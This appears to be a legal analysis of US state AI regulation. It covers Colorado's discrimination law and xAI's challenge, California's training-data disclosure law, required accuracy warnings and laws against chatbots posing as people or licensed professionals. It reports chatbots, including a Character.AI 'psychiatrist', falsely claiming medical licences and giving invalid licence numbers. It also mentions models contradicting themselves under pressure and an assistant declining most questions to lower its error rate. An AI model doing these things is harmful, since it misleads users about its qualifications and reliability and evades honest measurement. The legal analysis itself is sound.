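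Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability, so it covered unintended effects as well as deliberate bias. It exempted AI used to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

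Developers also had to give deployers documents about the risks and how they had reduced them, publish a summary, and report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

None of this required models to be truthful, but xAI turned the case into a dispute about truth by arguing that a model cannot both follow the evidence and avoid results that Colorado considers discriminatory.

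### xAI's compelled speech claim

xAI sued Philip Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, on 9 April 2026. It argued that every choice it makes in developing Grok is expressive, from selecting training data to writing the system prompt. One instruction in Grok's published prompts is that its answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the evidence supports them. To comply with the Colorado law, xAI said, it would have to retrain or restrict Grok to reflect the state's views on fairness.

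xAI's most useful precedent was *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create sites for same-sex weddings. xAI argued that Colorado was again forcing a private speaker to deliver the state's message. Citing *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, it also argued that users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers regardless of who counts as the speaker.

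Like other developers' claims to authorship, xAI's is stronger for a deliberate instruction about content than for a score that Grok gives a mortgage application. xAI would also need evidence that the law requires particular changes to Grok, yet it says in its complaint that the details of Grok's design are "irrelevant to this lawsuit". In March, a judge refused to suspend a California disclosure law partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

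One of xAI's examples shows how easily a company can mistake a reasoning error for political bias. A blogger told four chatbots that he needed petrol for his car and that the station was 100 feet away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Only Grok told him to drive. In its complaint, xAI suggests that the others had an "eco-bias", but a simpler explanation is that they failed to notice that the car had to be at the pump. If a regulator made the same mistake, it would punish companies for bias when their chatbots had only reasoned badly.

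xAI's legal argument doesn't depend on Grok being truthful. A developer that trained its model to stress equity would be making an expressive choice too, and could use the same argument against a state that ordered every chatbot to be "truth-seeking". If xAI's theory succeeded, it would therefore protect its competitors from a general version of the federal purchasing order.

### Colorado's best answer: decisions, not opinions

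The court paused the case before Colorado had to answer the complaint. The state's best argument would be that its law regulated decisions about people and left a chatbot free to express any opinion. Grok could have told a user that diversity programmes are unjust without violating the law, because the developer's duty concerned a system's "intended and contracted uses" in decisions such as hiring and lending.

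Suppose a warehouse uses Grok to shortlist job applicants, and Grok recommends 60 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women because it marks people down for gaps in employment. If the warehouse tells Grok to ignore gaps that have no bearing on the work, Grok might recommend 50 of the women. It would be applying a different standard to the same facts and would not have to make a false statement about anyone.

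The word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition also matters, because unequal results are not automatically illegal. Under federal employment law, for example, an employer can defend a test that excludes more women than men by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A court could read Colorado's law as allowing that defence. If so, an accurate test of whether applicants can lift the boxes would often be lawful.

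Predictions are a harder case. Suppose Grok's best estimate is that a borrower has a 12% chance of defaulting, and xAI lowers the figure to 9% to reduce a racial disparity. If xAI gives a bank the lower figure as a pure forecast, it misleads the bank. But the law did not require that adjustment. The bank could keep the 12% estimate and change its rules for approving loans, or xAI could tell the bank that it had adjusted the figure.

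In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court refused to let Colorado regulate a counsellor's words as conduct by calling them treatment. A hiring decision is different because it has an effect beyond the words used, which is that someone does not get a job. Courts have long allowed laws against hiring discrimination even though employers discriminate partly through words, such as a sign saying that only white people may apply.

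xAI's best reply is that the law reached well beyond decisions. It covered "any content" used as a basis for one, which could include interview questions or a summary of someone's writing. A court might have solved this by reading the law narrowly, or by blocking it only for such uses.

The exemption for diversity would have been harder to defend. xAI called it viewpoint discrimination because Colorado tolerated unequal results that served one purpose but not others. The state could reply that a purpose is not a viewpoint. The exemption covers conduct, such as an employer advertising at more colleges to attract a wider range of applicants, whether or not the employer believes in diversity as a political cause. On that view, the exemption raises a question about equal treatment more than one about speech.

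### The Justice Department's separate claim

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's suit on 24 April, arguing that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but excused some discrimination meant to advance diversity. In the department's view, companies would have to adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid liability.

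In its press release, the department also accused such laws of forcing AI models to "produce false results", but the court could rule on its legal claim without deciding whether Grok's output was true or whether it was speech. The department had a procedural reason for using equal protection, since a federal statute gives it a right to join important equal protection cases. A win on this claim alone would settle very little about honesty requirements.

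### A paused suit over a repealed law

On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement of Colorado's law at the request of all the parties, who expected the legislature to change it. He did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. His order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement passed in that legislative session. Colorado cannot investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules.

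Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, repealing the 2024 law before it took effect. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that the FTC's July proposal still used the old law's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as narrower. Deployers must tell people when they use AI to materially influence a consequential decision. If the person is refused or gets worse terms, the deployer must explain the AI's role, and the person can seek correction of inaccurate personal data.

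That right to correction covers factual errors, such as a wrong employment date, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Other accuracy laws could copy this distinction, because an official can check a date against a record without deciding whether the applicant deserved the job.

The new law has not ended discrimination liability. Holland & Knight (2026) report that it voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology. But xAI will find it harder to maintain that Colorado would make it redesign Grok around the state's idea of fairness, because the new law mainly concerns notices, explanations and corrections.

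The state held a hearing on its draft rules on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would not see final rules until shortly before January. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated on 16 November, lists the case as open and shows no request for an injunction. If Colorado adopted its rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. No judge has yet ruled on any of xAI's constitutional claims against Colorado.

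### Missouri's inquiry into a ranking

Missouri offers a simpler example of a government objecting to a chatbot's opinions. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the state's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three had put Trump last. Bailey considered this misleading, citing Trump's Jewish relatives and support for Israel, and demanded records about how the companies trained and designed their chatbots. He suggested the companies might have violated Missouri's consumer protection law.

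Bailey presented this as a question of accuracy, but a ranking of presidents has no correct answer until someone decides what to count. One person might give most weight to policy towards Israel, another to hate crimes during each presidency, and a third to the president's own remarks. A chatbot could state every relevant fact correctly and still rank Trump first or last. Inventing a quotation to support its ranking could violate a truthfulness requirement, but weighing the evidence differently from the attorney general could not.

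Bailey's choice of companies also looked selective. He did not write to xAI, although Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X that same week. He left office in September 2025, and no lawsuit over the rankings appears to have followed. Even without a lawsuit, the companies might have had grounds to resist his demand. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting about X.

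### How an accuracy rule can favour a viewpoint

A rule that prohibited chatbots from ranking Trump last would discriminate by viewpoint on its face. A neutral-sounding rule that "chatbots must rank presidents accurately" would also discriminate by viewpoint if the official enforcing it treated only one ranking as accurate. Courts can consider both a rule's wording and how the government defines and enforces it.

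Definitions can have the same effect. Executive Order 14319 requires truth, but it also describes DEI as including "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, and treats DEI as a threat to accuracy. Suppose a user asks why fewer families own homes in a certain neighbourhood. An accurate answer might mention that federal officials in the 1930s graded neighbourhoods for lending partly by race. An agency could decide that this answer meets the first principle's requirement of historical accuracy, or that it breaks the second principle's ban on ideology. Vought's guidance reduces the problem slightly by omitting the words "such as DEI" when it restates the neutrality principle.

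Such a definition may be unwise in a federal contract, but it is probably lawful, because the government is choosing what its own assistant will tell people. If Congress imposed the same definition on every chatbot sold to the public, a court that treated output as protected speech would probably find viewpoint discrimination. Using the word "truth" in the statute would not help, because the dispute would be about who gets to apply it.

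Testing for political balance does not solve this problem. Vought suggests giving models pairs of politically opposed prompts and comparing the answers. This can reveal a double standard, such as a model writing a poem praising one party's candidate but refusing to write one for the other. The method works less well for factual questions. Suppose an evaluator asks 20 questions about which party's presidents had the better record on some economic measure, and the correct answer is the same party for 14 of them. A truthful model would look biased, while one trained to split its answers evenly would get at least four wrong.

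## California's training-data law and other required disclosures

A state that cannot order chatbots to give true answers may still be able to make companies publish facts that help people judge those answers. Officials would not have to decide what is true, and developers could still train their models as they liked. The First Amendment still applies, because an order to publish something compels speech. Courts disagree about how strict a test such an order must pass. The leading AI case on the question is xAI's challenge to a California law on training data.

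### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train a generative AI system before they offer it to Californians, even for free, and again before each substantial update. It also covers systems released since January 2022.

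The statute lists twelve topics that developers must cover. They must describe where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, what kinds of data it contains and roughly how much there is. They must disclose whether it includes personal information, aggregate consumer information or material under copyright, trademark or patent, and when they collected and first used it. They must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why they cleaned or altered the data, and whether they used synthetic (machine-generated) data.

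California's training-data law has no exemption for small companies and no penalties of its own, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

The law's definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, such as by training an existing model on new data. If the boiler company trained a model on its own misleading brochures, it would probably have to list them as a source, and homeowners could take that into account when judging the model's advice. If the company only instructed the model to disparage heat pumps, the summary would not reveal the instruction, because it covers only training data.

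The summaries published so far are very general. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's also names broad groups of data, so an illustrator could not use it to find out whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings.

### Why xAI lost the first round

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compelled it to speak, was too vague to follow and took its trade secrets. It asked Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, to suspend the law as applied to the company. He refused on 4 March 2026, in an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length.

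Bernal first had to decide whether the summaries were commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions he must follow, starts from strict scrutiny when a law makes a company publish something, unless the required speech is commercial. A dataset summary does not propose a sale, but the Ninth Circuit has also allowed required disclosures that give the parties to an "actual or potential" transaction information about it. Bernal reasoned that people choosing between AI models are parties to such a transaction, and that the summaries would help them decide which model to use or rely on.

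xAI argued that the law's real purpose was political. It quoted a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and accused California of trying to change Grok's answers by targeting the data that goes into them. Bernal noted that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Nothing in the law let the state censor a model because of its data. A customer might simply want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data before relying on it. Others might use the summaries to avoid models they considered biased, but Bernal thought customers were entitled to do that.

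He then chose between the two tests for commercial speech, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But he applied *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and AB 2013 was even further from that setting. The choice matters because under *Central Hudson* the state must prove that its disclosure works and requires no more than necessary.

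xAI doubted that the summaries had any value to consumers. Bernal thought this "strains credulity", since it meant that not one consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he accepted that evidence might later show the summaries to be of little use in important decisions, or the law to be broader than its purpose required. Consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning eventually, which was not enough, because a company that wants a law suspended before trial must show that it will probably win.

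xAI may find some of that evidence in the summaries published so far. If every developer reports using public internet data, licensed material and synthetic text, buyers cannot use the summaries to choose between developers. California could require a full list of sources, which would give buyers more information but also increase the burden on developers and strengthen xAI's trade-secret objection.

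### The appeal

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and none appears to have followed by early December. Bernal has paused proceedings in his own court, and AB 2013 remains in force.

xAI wants the appeals court to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test for factual information about products. Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, reports that xAI compares its data to the formula for Coca-Cola and that the law's supporters compare the summary to an ingredient label. The label is closer to what the statute demands, since a developer need not publish its methods or the data itself. But xAI has a point that a rival may learn more from a list of sources than a soft-drink maker learns from the word "sugar",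 because the rival can go and collect the same data. California's lawyers answer that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal.

Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is difficult for California because the list of twelve topics is not exhaustive, and almost any fact about a company might interest some customer.

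The disclosure argument most relevant to accuracy comes from a group of AI researchers and two organisations. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they told a US appeals court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. One of their examples is benchmark contamination, which occurs when a test's questions were also in the training data. A model can then score well from memory and do much worse on new questions, so a buyer who sees only the score will trust the model too much. However, a high-level summary might not reveal contamination unless the developer named the test among its sources.

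A broad ruling for xAI would affect much more than training-data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws at risk. SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The judges could also rule narrowly. They are reviewing only Bernal's refusal to suspend the law, and they could agree that xAI has too little evidence so far without deciding which test applies. A win for xAI on vagueness or trade secrets would also threaten other transparency laws less than a broad ruling would.

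The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Many lawyers understood *Zauderer* roughly this way until 2018.

### How far Zauderer reaches

The doubts grew with *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a Supreme Court case about crisis pregnancy centres, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. California required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no medical licence. The Court held that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

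The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to the first notice because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The second notice concerned the centres themselves, but the Court found it unduly burdensome even if *Zauderer* applied. Centres would have had to print it in their advertisements in as many as thirteen languages, and California had shown only a hypothetical need for it.

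Chen objects that a fact cannot in itself be controversial. People now dispute the causes of climate change and the results of elections regardless of the evidence, so a test that depends on controversy lets opponents defeat a disclosure just by disputing it. He would generally allow a required disclosure that is objectively true, reasonable in content and scope, and helpful to a legitimate state interest. The Supreme Court has not adopted that rule.

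The Ninth Circuit has since reached results that are hard to reconcile. An ordinance in Berkeley, California, made shops warn mobile phone buyers that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to radio-frequency radiation above federal guidelines. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued, but in 2019 the court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the ordinance. Courthouse News reported the judges' reasoning that federal regulators already required similar information in user manuals and that the notice did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy".

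In 2023 the same court ruled against a cancer warning for glyphosate, a common weedkiller. California requires warnings about chemicals it lists as causing cancer, and it listed glyphosate after an international cancer agency classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency, however, had concluded that glyphosate was not hazardous to people. California offered several wordings, but Inside Class Actions' *Citing First Amendment Issues, Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement* (2023) reports that the judges rejected them all because each conveyed that glyphosate is unsafe, which is "at best, disputed".

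The warning therefore fell outside *Zauderer*, and it also failed the intermediate test. The court explained that warning people of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" does not directly advance public health, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*. The state also had less burdensome ways to spread its message, according to *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the growers.

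Two 2024 decisions concerned longer reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's social network challenged a California law that made platforms report how they moderated several kinds of content chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without the reporting requirements, according to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta*. But the judges suggested that a state could make a platform disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

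*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law on children's use of online services. The law required companies to report on the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content, and to describe how they would reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, because a company would have to "opine" on what was harmful. A later order blocking the law was back before the court in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026).

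### Reporting a fact or adopting a judgement

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be separating disclosures about how a product works from those that include the government's own views or make the product look harmful. They caution that no court has made this distinction a formal rule, but it fits most of the results.

A disclosure can be literally true and still fall on the wrong side of that line. The cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and one of California's proposed warnings added that the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed, but the court still objected to the overall message.

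Berkeley's notice also had an overall message. Judge Michelle Friedland objected in dissent that the city had never tried to prove that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, a point CTIA (2019) stressed in asking the Supreme Court to take the case. Her objection matters only if shoppers would take the notice to mean that carrying a phone this way was unsafe. The best way to reconcile the two decisions is probably to note that the phone notice referred buyers to an existing federal guideline, while a federal agency had rejected the conclusion behind the cancer warning.

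A legislator drafting an AI disclosure should therefore check that the company can complete the statement from its own records, or by following a fixed procedure, without taking a position on a disputed question. The reports in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* failed because companies could not do this. The statement should also not lead an ordinary reader to a conclusion that informed people dispute, as the glyphosate warning did.

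Most of AB 2013 passes both checks, since those parts cover facts a developer knows, such as whether it bought a dataset and when it began collecting data. xAI probably has its strongest case against the requirements to explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned it. If a developer removed pages it considered hateful, its explanation would reveal an editorial judgement. But the developer would be describing, in its own words, a judgement it had already made, and would not have to agree with California's view of what is hateful.

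### Measured error rates

Suppose a state requires developers to ask their AI systems 1,000 questions about tax deadlines and benefit rules, check the answers against published regulations and post the results. Developers would be reporting the outcome of a procedure, much as a restaurant posts its inspection grade. If a court treated the report as commercial speech, the lenient test would fit fairly well.

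If the state required companies to disclose an assistant's error rate, it should also require the number of questions the assistant declined to answer. Requiring the error rate alone would reward evasion, as a cap on lying would. Suppose two assistants are each asked 1,000 questions. One answers them all and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The other declines 600 and gets 12 of the remaining 400 wrong. Its error rate is only 3%, but most people who asked it a question would get no answer.

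The government's opinions can also affect the score through the choice of questions. Officials can check an answer about a filing deadline against the tax code. If they added questions about whether a tax is fair, the published percentage would partly measure how often the model agreed with them, and a developer could object to being forced to advertise the state's opinions.

The wording of the result matters for the same reason. A developer that ran the MASK test could report as fact that its model, under pressure, contradicted its neutral answers in 30% of scenarios. "This model lies 30% of the time" is a different claim. It presents a laboratory result as a measure of everyday use, and it equates such a contradiction with lying, which philosophers and engineers could reasonably dispute. The first version would be much easier to defend in court, although fewer users would understand it.

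### What a model is trained to favour

A state might require a company to disclose its model's aims by publishing any written principles or standing instructions it already uses. The judges in *X Corp.* suggested that platforms could be required to disclose their existing policies, and a developer's principles are similar. The company would be reporting a fact about its product without having to call its instructions biased.

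A state might instead require every developer to describe its model's political leanings, or to explain how it handles racism and misinformation. Such a requirement would closely resemble the law in *X Corp.*, because the state would choose the contested categories and require the company to classify its conduct under them. A developer that believes its model is accurate could honestly report only that it has no political bias, which would not help anyone. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed disclaimers about steering raise the same difficulty.

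A company that must publish its existing documents can still avoid disclosing an awkward principle by never writing it down. A state could reduce this problem by also requiring companies to publish the instructions they give to the people who rate the model's answers, since those usually have to be in writing. But objections about burden and trade secrets grow stronger as the state demands more internal documents.

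### A warning that answers may be wrong

The simplest disclosure is a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes. New York legislators have considered requiring one in Senate Bill 934. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* criticised that bill along with others on labelling AI-made images and video. FIRE objected that the bills were not aimed at any specific problem, and that labels make honest people's work look deceptive. The second objection applies to a label that stays attached to what a user creates. It has little force against a notice in the chatbot's own window, because that notice does not appear on what the user writes with the chatbot, such as a homeowner's letter to a newspaper.

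Such a notice ought to pass the *Zauderer* test if it is short. It is true of every current chatbot, it concerns the company's own product, and many companies already display one. The requirement could become unduly burdensome if the state demanded the notice in every answer or in very large type. The notice might also help companies in court, as OpenAI's warnings did when Mark Walters sued for libel. A legislature that wanted to protect people from false accusations would therefore have to specify that posting the notice is not a defence.

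If *Central Hudson* applies instead, the state must show that the notice works. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested warnings of this kind in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), a randomised online experiment with 400 participants. The tasks were logic questions from the American law school entrance exam and estimates of numbers from images. Participants answered each question alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers altered the advice in one of three ways, one of which was adding a disclaimer. The changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally no better at telling when to follow advice.

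Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user who sees no warning acts on 90% of each, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a permanent notice lowers that rate to 80%, she acts on 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. She avoids two mistakes but ignores eight more right answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on the subject, since acting on one wrong drug dose may do more harm than ignoring many right answers about train times.

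The state's lawyers would therefore have to define its interest carefully. The experiment gives some support to a law meant to reduce blind trust, but much less to one meant to help users tell good answers from bad ones.

A warning inside an AI's answer may work better. In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

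A law specifying when developers' models must express doubt would regulate the answers themselves. An official would have to decide how much doubt was appropriate on questions such as the causes of a war. A state could avoid this by requiring disclosure only of events that the software can record. For example, a chatbot might have to tell the user whenever it has not opened a document he asked it to summarise. ChatGPT gave this kind of notice in the Walters case.

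## Laws against chatbots posing as people or licensed professionals

Several states have laws against chatbots posing as people or licensed professionals. These laws rely on facts that a company running a chatbot already knows, namely that the chatbot is a machine and has never held a medical licence. They are the narrowest honesty requirements, in the loose sense, now in force in the United States. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a free speech challenge to any of them.

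### What the statutes require

The oldest of these laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot, meaning an automated online account, to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the person running the bot intends to deceive people about the content of the message in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law.

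The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes an earlier, broader version of the bill that covered misleading bots whatever their purpose and required online platforms to respond to users' reports. The final law is easier to defend because deceiving people to make a sale is close to fraud, but it probably misses many companion chatbots. A chatbot that tells a user it is a nurse isn't selling anything, unless a court counts the user's next subscription payment as a purchase that the lie encouraged.

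The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake one for a human, the operator must display a clear notice that the chatbot is artificially generated, whatever the operator's intent. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI even if no one would be fooled. By default, it must also repeat this disclosure to the minor at least every three hours and suggest a break. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, would have required operators to show the recurring notice to all users.

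SB 243 does not expressly forbid a chatbot from denying that it is a machine, so an operator might comply by displaying a conspicuous disclosure banner above a character that claims to be human. Utah comes closer to banning such denials, because it requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks. The National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists Utah among several states with broader chatbot laws.

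The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the state's bans on unlicensed use of medical titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title in its advertising or "functionality". The bans had explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). AB 489 also prohibits words implying that a licensed human is providing the system's care or advice. Unlike the 2019 law, it has no intent requirement and no defence for companies that disclose the truth elsewhere. It covers only health care, so a chatbot posing as a lawyer would fall under other laws, such as Section 5, which the FTC used against DoNotPay.

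New York and Washington passed laws requiring companion chatbots to remind all users that they are not talking to a person. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that both states require a reminder every three hours. New York's law took effect in November 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

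| Law | Trigger | Requirement | Who is liable | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001, in force since 2019 | Intent to mislead people about a bot to make a sale or sway a vote | Disclose the bot | The person using the bot | No penalty of its own |
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A reasonable person would be fooled, or the user is a known minor | A clear notice; for minors, repeated every three hours | The platform's operator | Injured users can recover their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
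| California AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Words implying a health care licence | Do not use them | Developers and deployers | Each use is a violation; licensing boards can seek court orders |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Any companion conversation | A notice at least every three hours | The operator | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Any companion conversation | A notice every three hours, or hourly for minors | The operator | Suits under consumer protection law |

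None of the five laws requires companies to recite an official script. More rules are coming because Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon also passed chatbot laws in 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Newsom signed a package of laws in September that includes limits on chatbot sessions.

### Why a false licence is easier to ban than a false medal

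*Alvarez* could be read to invalidate these laws, because the false claim to a medal in that case was also a deliberate lie about a single checkable fact. A state therefore has to show more than such a lie to defend them.

A state defending such a law can point to the person who relies on the lie. Someone who believes that a psychiatrist has assessed him may skip a real appointment, whereas nobody at the water district seems to have decided anything because of Alvarez's false claim to a medal. Justice Breyer distinguished laws against impersonating public officials on similar grounds, noting that they usually concern acts of impersonation and may require proof that someone was deceived into doing something. AB 489's ban on implying that a human professional is involved likewise applies when a system offers care or advice. A law that barred chatbots from ever using the word "doctor" about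 themselves would look much more like the Stolen Valor Act.

The commercial setting also helps the state. When a company sells advice, a court would probably treat a statement about who is giving it as commercial speech, because the statement describes the service. False commercial speech gets no protection under *Central Hudson*. A required notice that a chatbot is software fits the *Zauderer* test well, because it states an undisputed fact about the service. An unduly large or frequent notice could still fail, as California's notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres did.

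These laws also deprive listeners of very little information, because a company that can't call its chatbot a doctor can still provide the same medical information if it describes the chatbot honestly.

FIRE, a free speech group, objects in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that blanket warnings cover many ordinary conversations in which nobody needs one. That is a fair criticism of New York's approach but less so of SB 243, which requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be fooled. Still, a cautious operator that cannot predict what a court will consider reasonable may show everyone the notice.

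Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots have far weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users. He relies partly on Judge Conway's order in Garcia's case, though it left the question open. States do not need such an ambitious argument to defend a simple notice requirement, which could well survive even if courts fully protected chatbot output.

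### Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot psychiatrist

Pennsylvania brought the most important case so far under an existing licensing law. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed against Character Technologies on 1 May, describes how a state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

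The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to hold a licence there and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

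Pennsylvania wants a court order against Character.AI, not damages, and its Medical Practice Act does not require proof that anyone was injured. The state's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* says it is seeking a preliminary injunction and calls the suit the first such action announced by a governor. There appears to have been no ruling as of early December 2026. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Texas has also investigated the company over chatbots posing as mental health professionals.

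Other companies' chatbots do the same. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave the news organisation Spotlight PA a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted.

A licence number is unusually good evidence because an official can check it against the state's register. Character Technologies could also have found Emilie as the investigator did, by searching its platform for a word. The company would find it much harder to guarantee that none of the platform's more than eighteen million characters ever claims a licence.

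Suppose one in ten of Emilie's 45,500 interactions would have included such a claim, and a filter blocked 99% of them. About 45 would still get through, and AB 489 would treat each as a separate violation despite the company's care. The company might then delete every fictional doctor, a small version of the problem in *Smith v. California*. A law that required reasonable measures instead would give the company less reason to remove lawful fiction.

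### When the user asked for the pretence

On some of the sites that Spotlight PA tested, the reporter had to write a description to create a doctor, and so knew that the doctor was invented. Character Technologies could argue that Emilie's description likewise made it clear that the chat was fiction, with a role for the user. The investigator had even created a character of his own to talk to the others.

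SB 243 requires notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. An adult who asks a chatbot to play an army surgeon in 1916 would not be misled, so no notice is needed. AB 489 bans implying that a licensed human is involved and has no exception for fiction, but a court could read the ban as covering only advice about the user's real circumstances. Under that reading, the ban would not apply to the surgeon treating an imaginary soldier.

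Emilie's case is harder because the conversation turned to what looked like the user's own illness, and he asked about a licence in the state where he lived. Legislators could require a chatbot to stop posing as a doctor whenever a user seeks real medical help. But software can't always detect this, since a user might ask "Are you really a doctor?" as part of the story.

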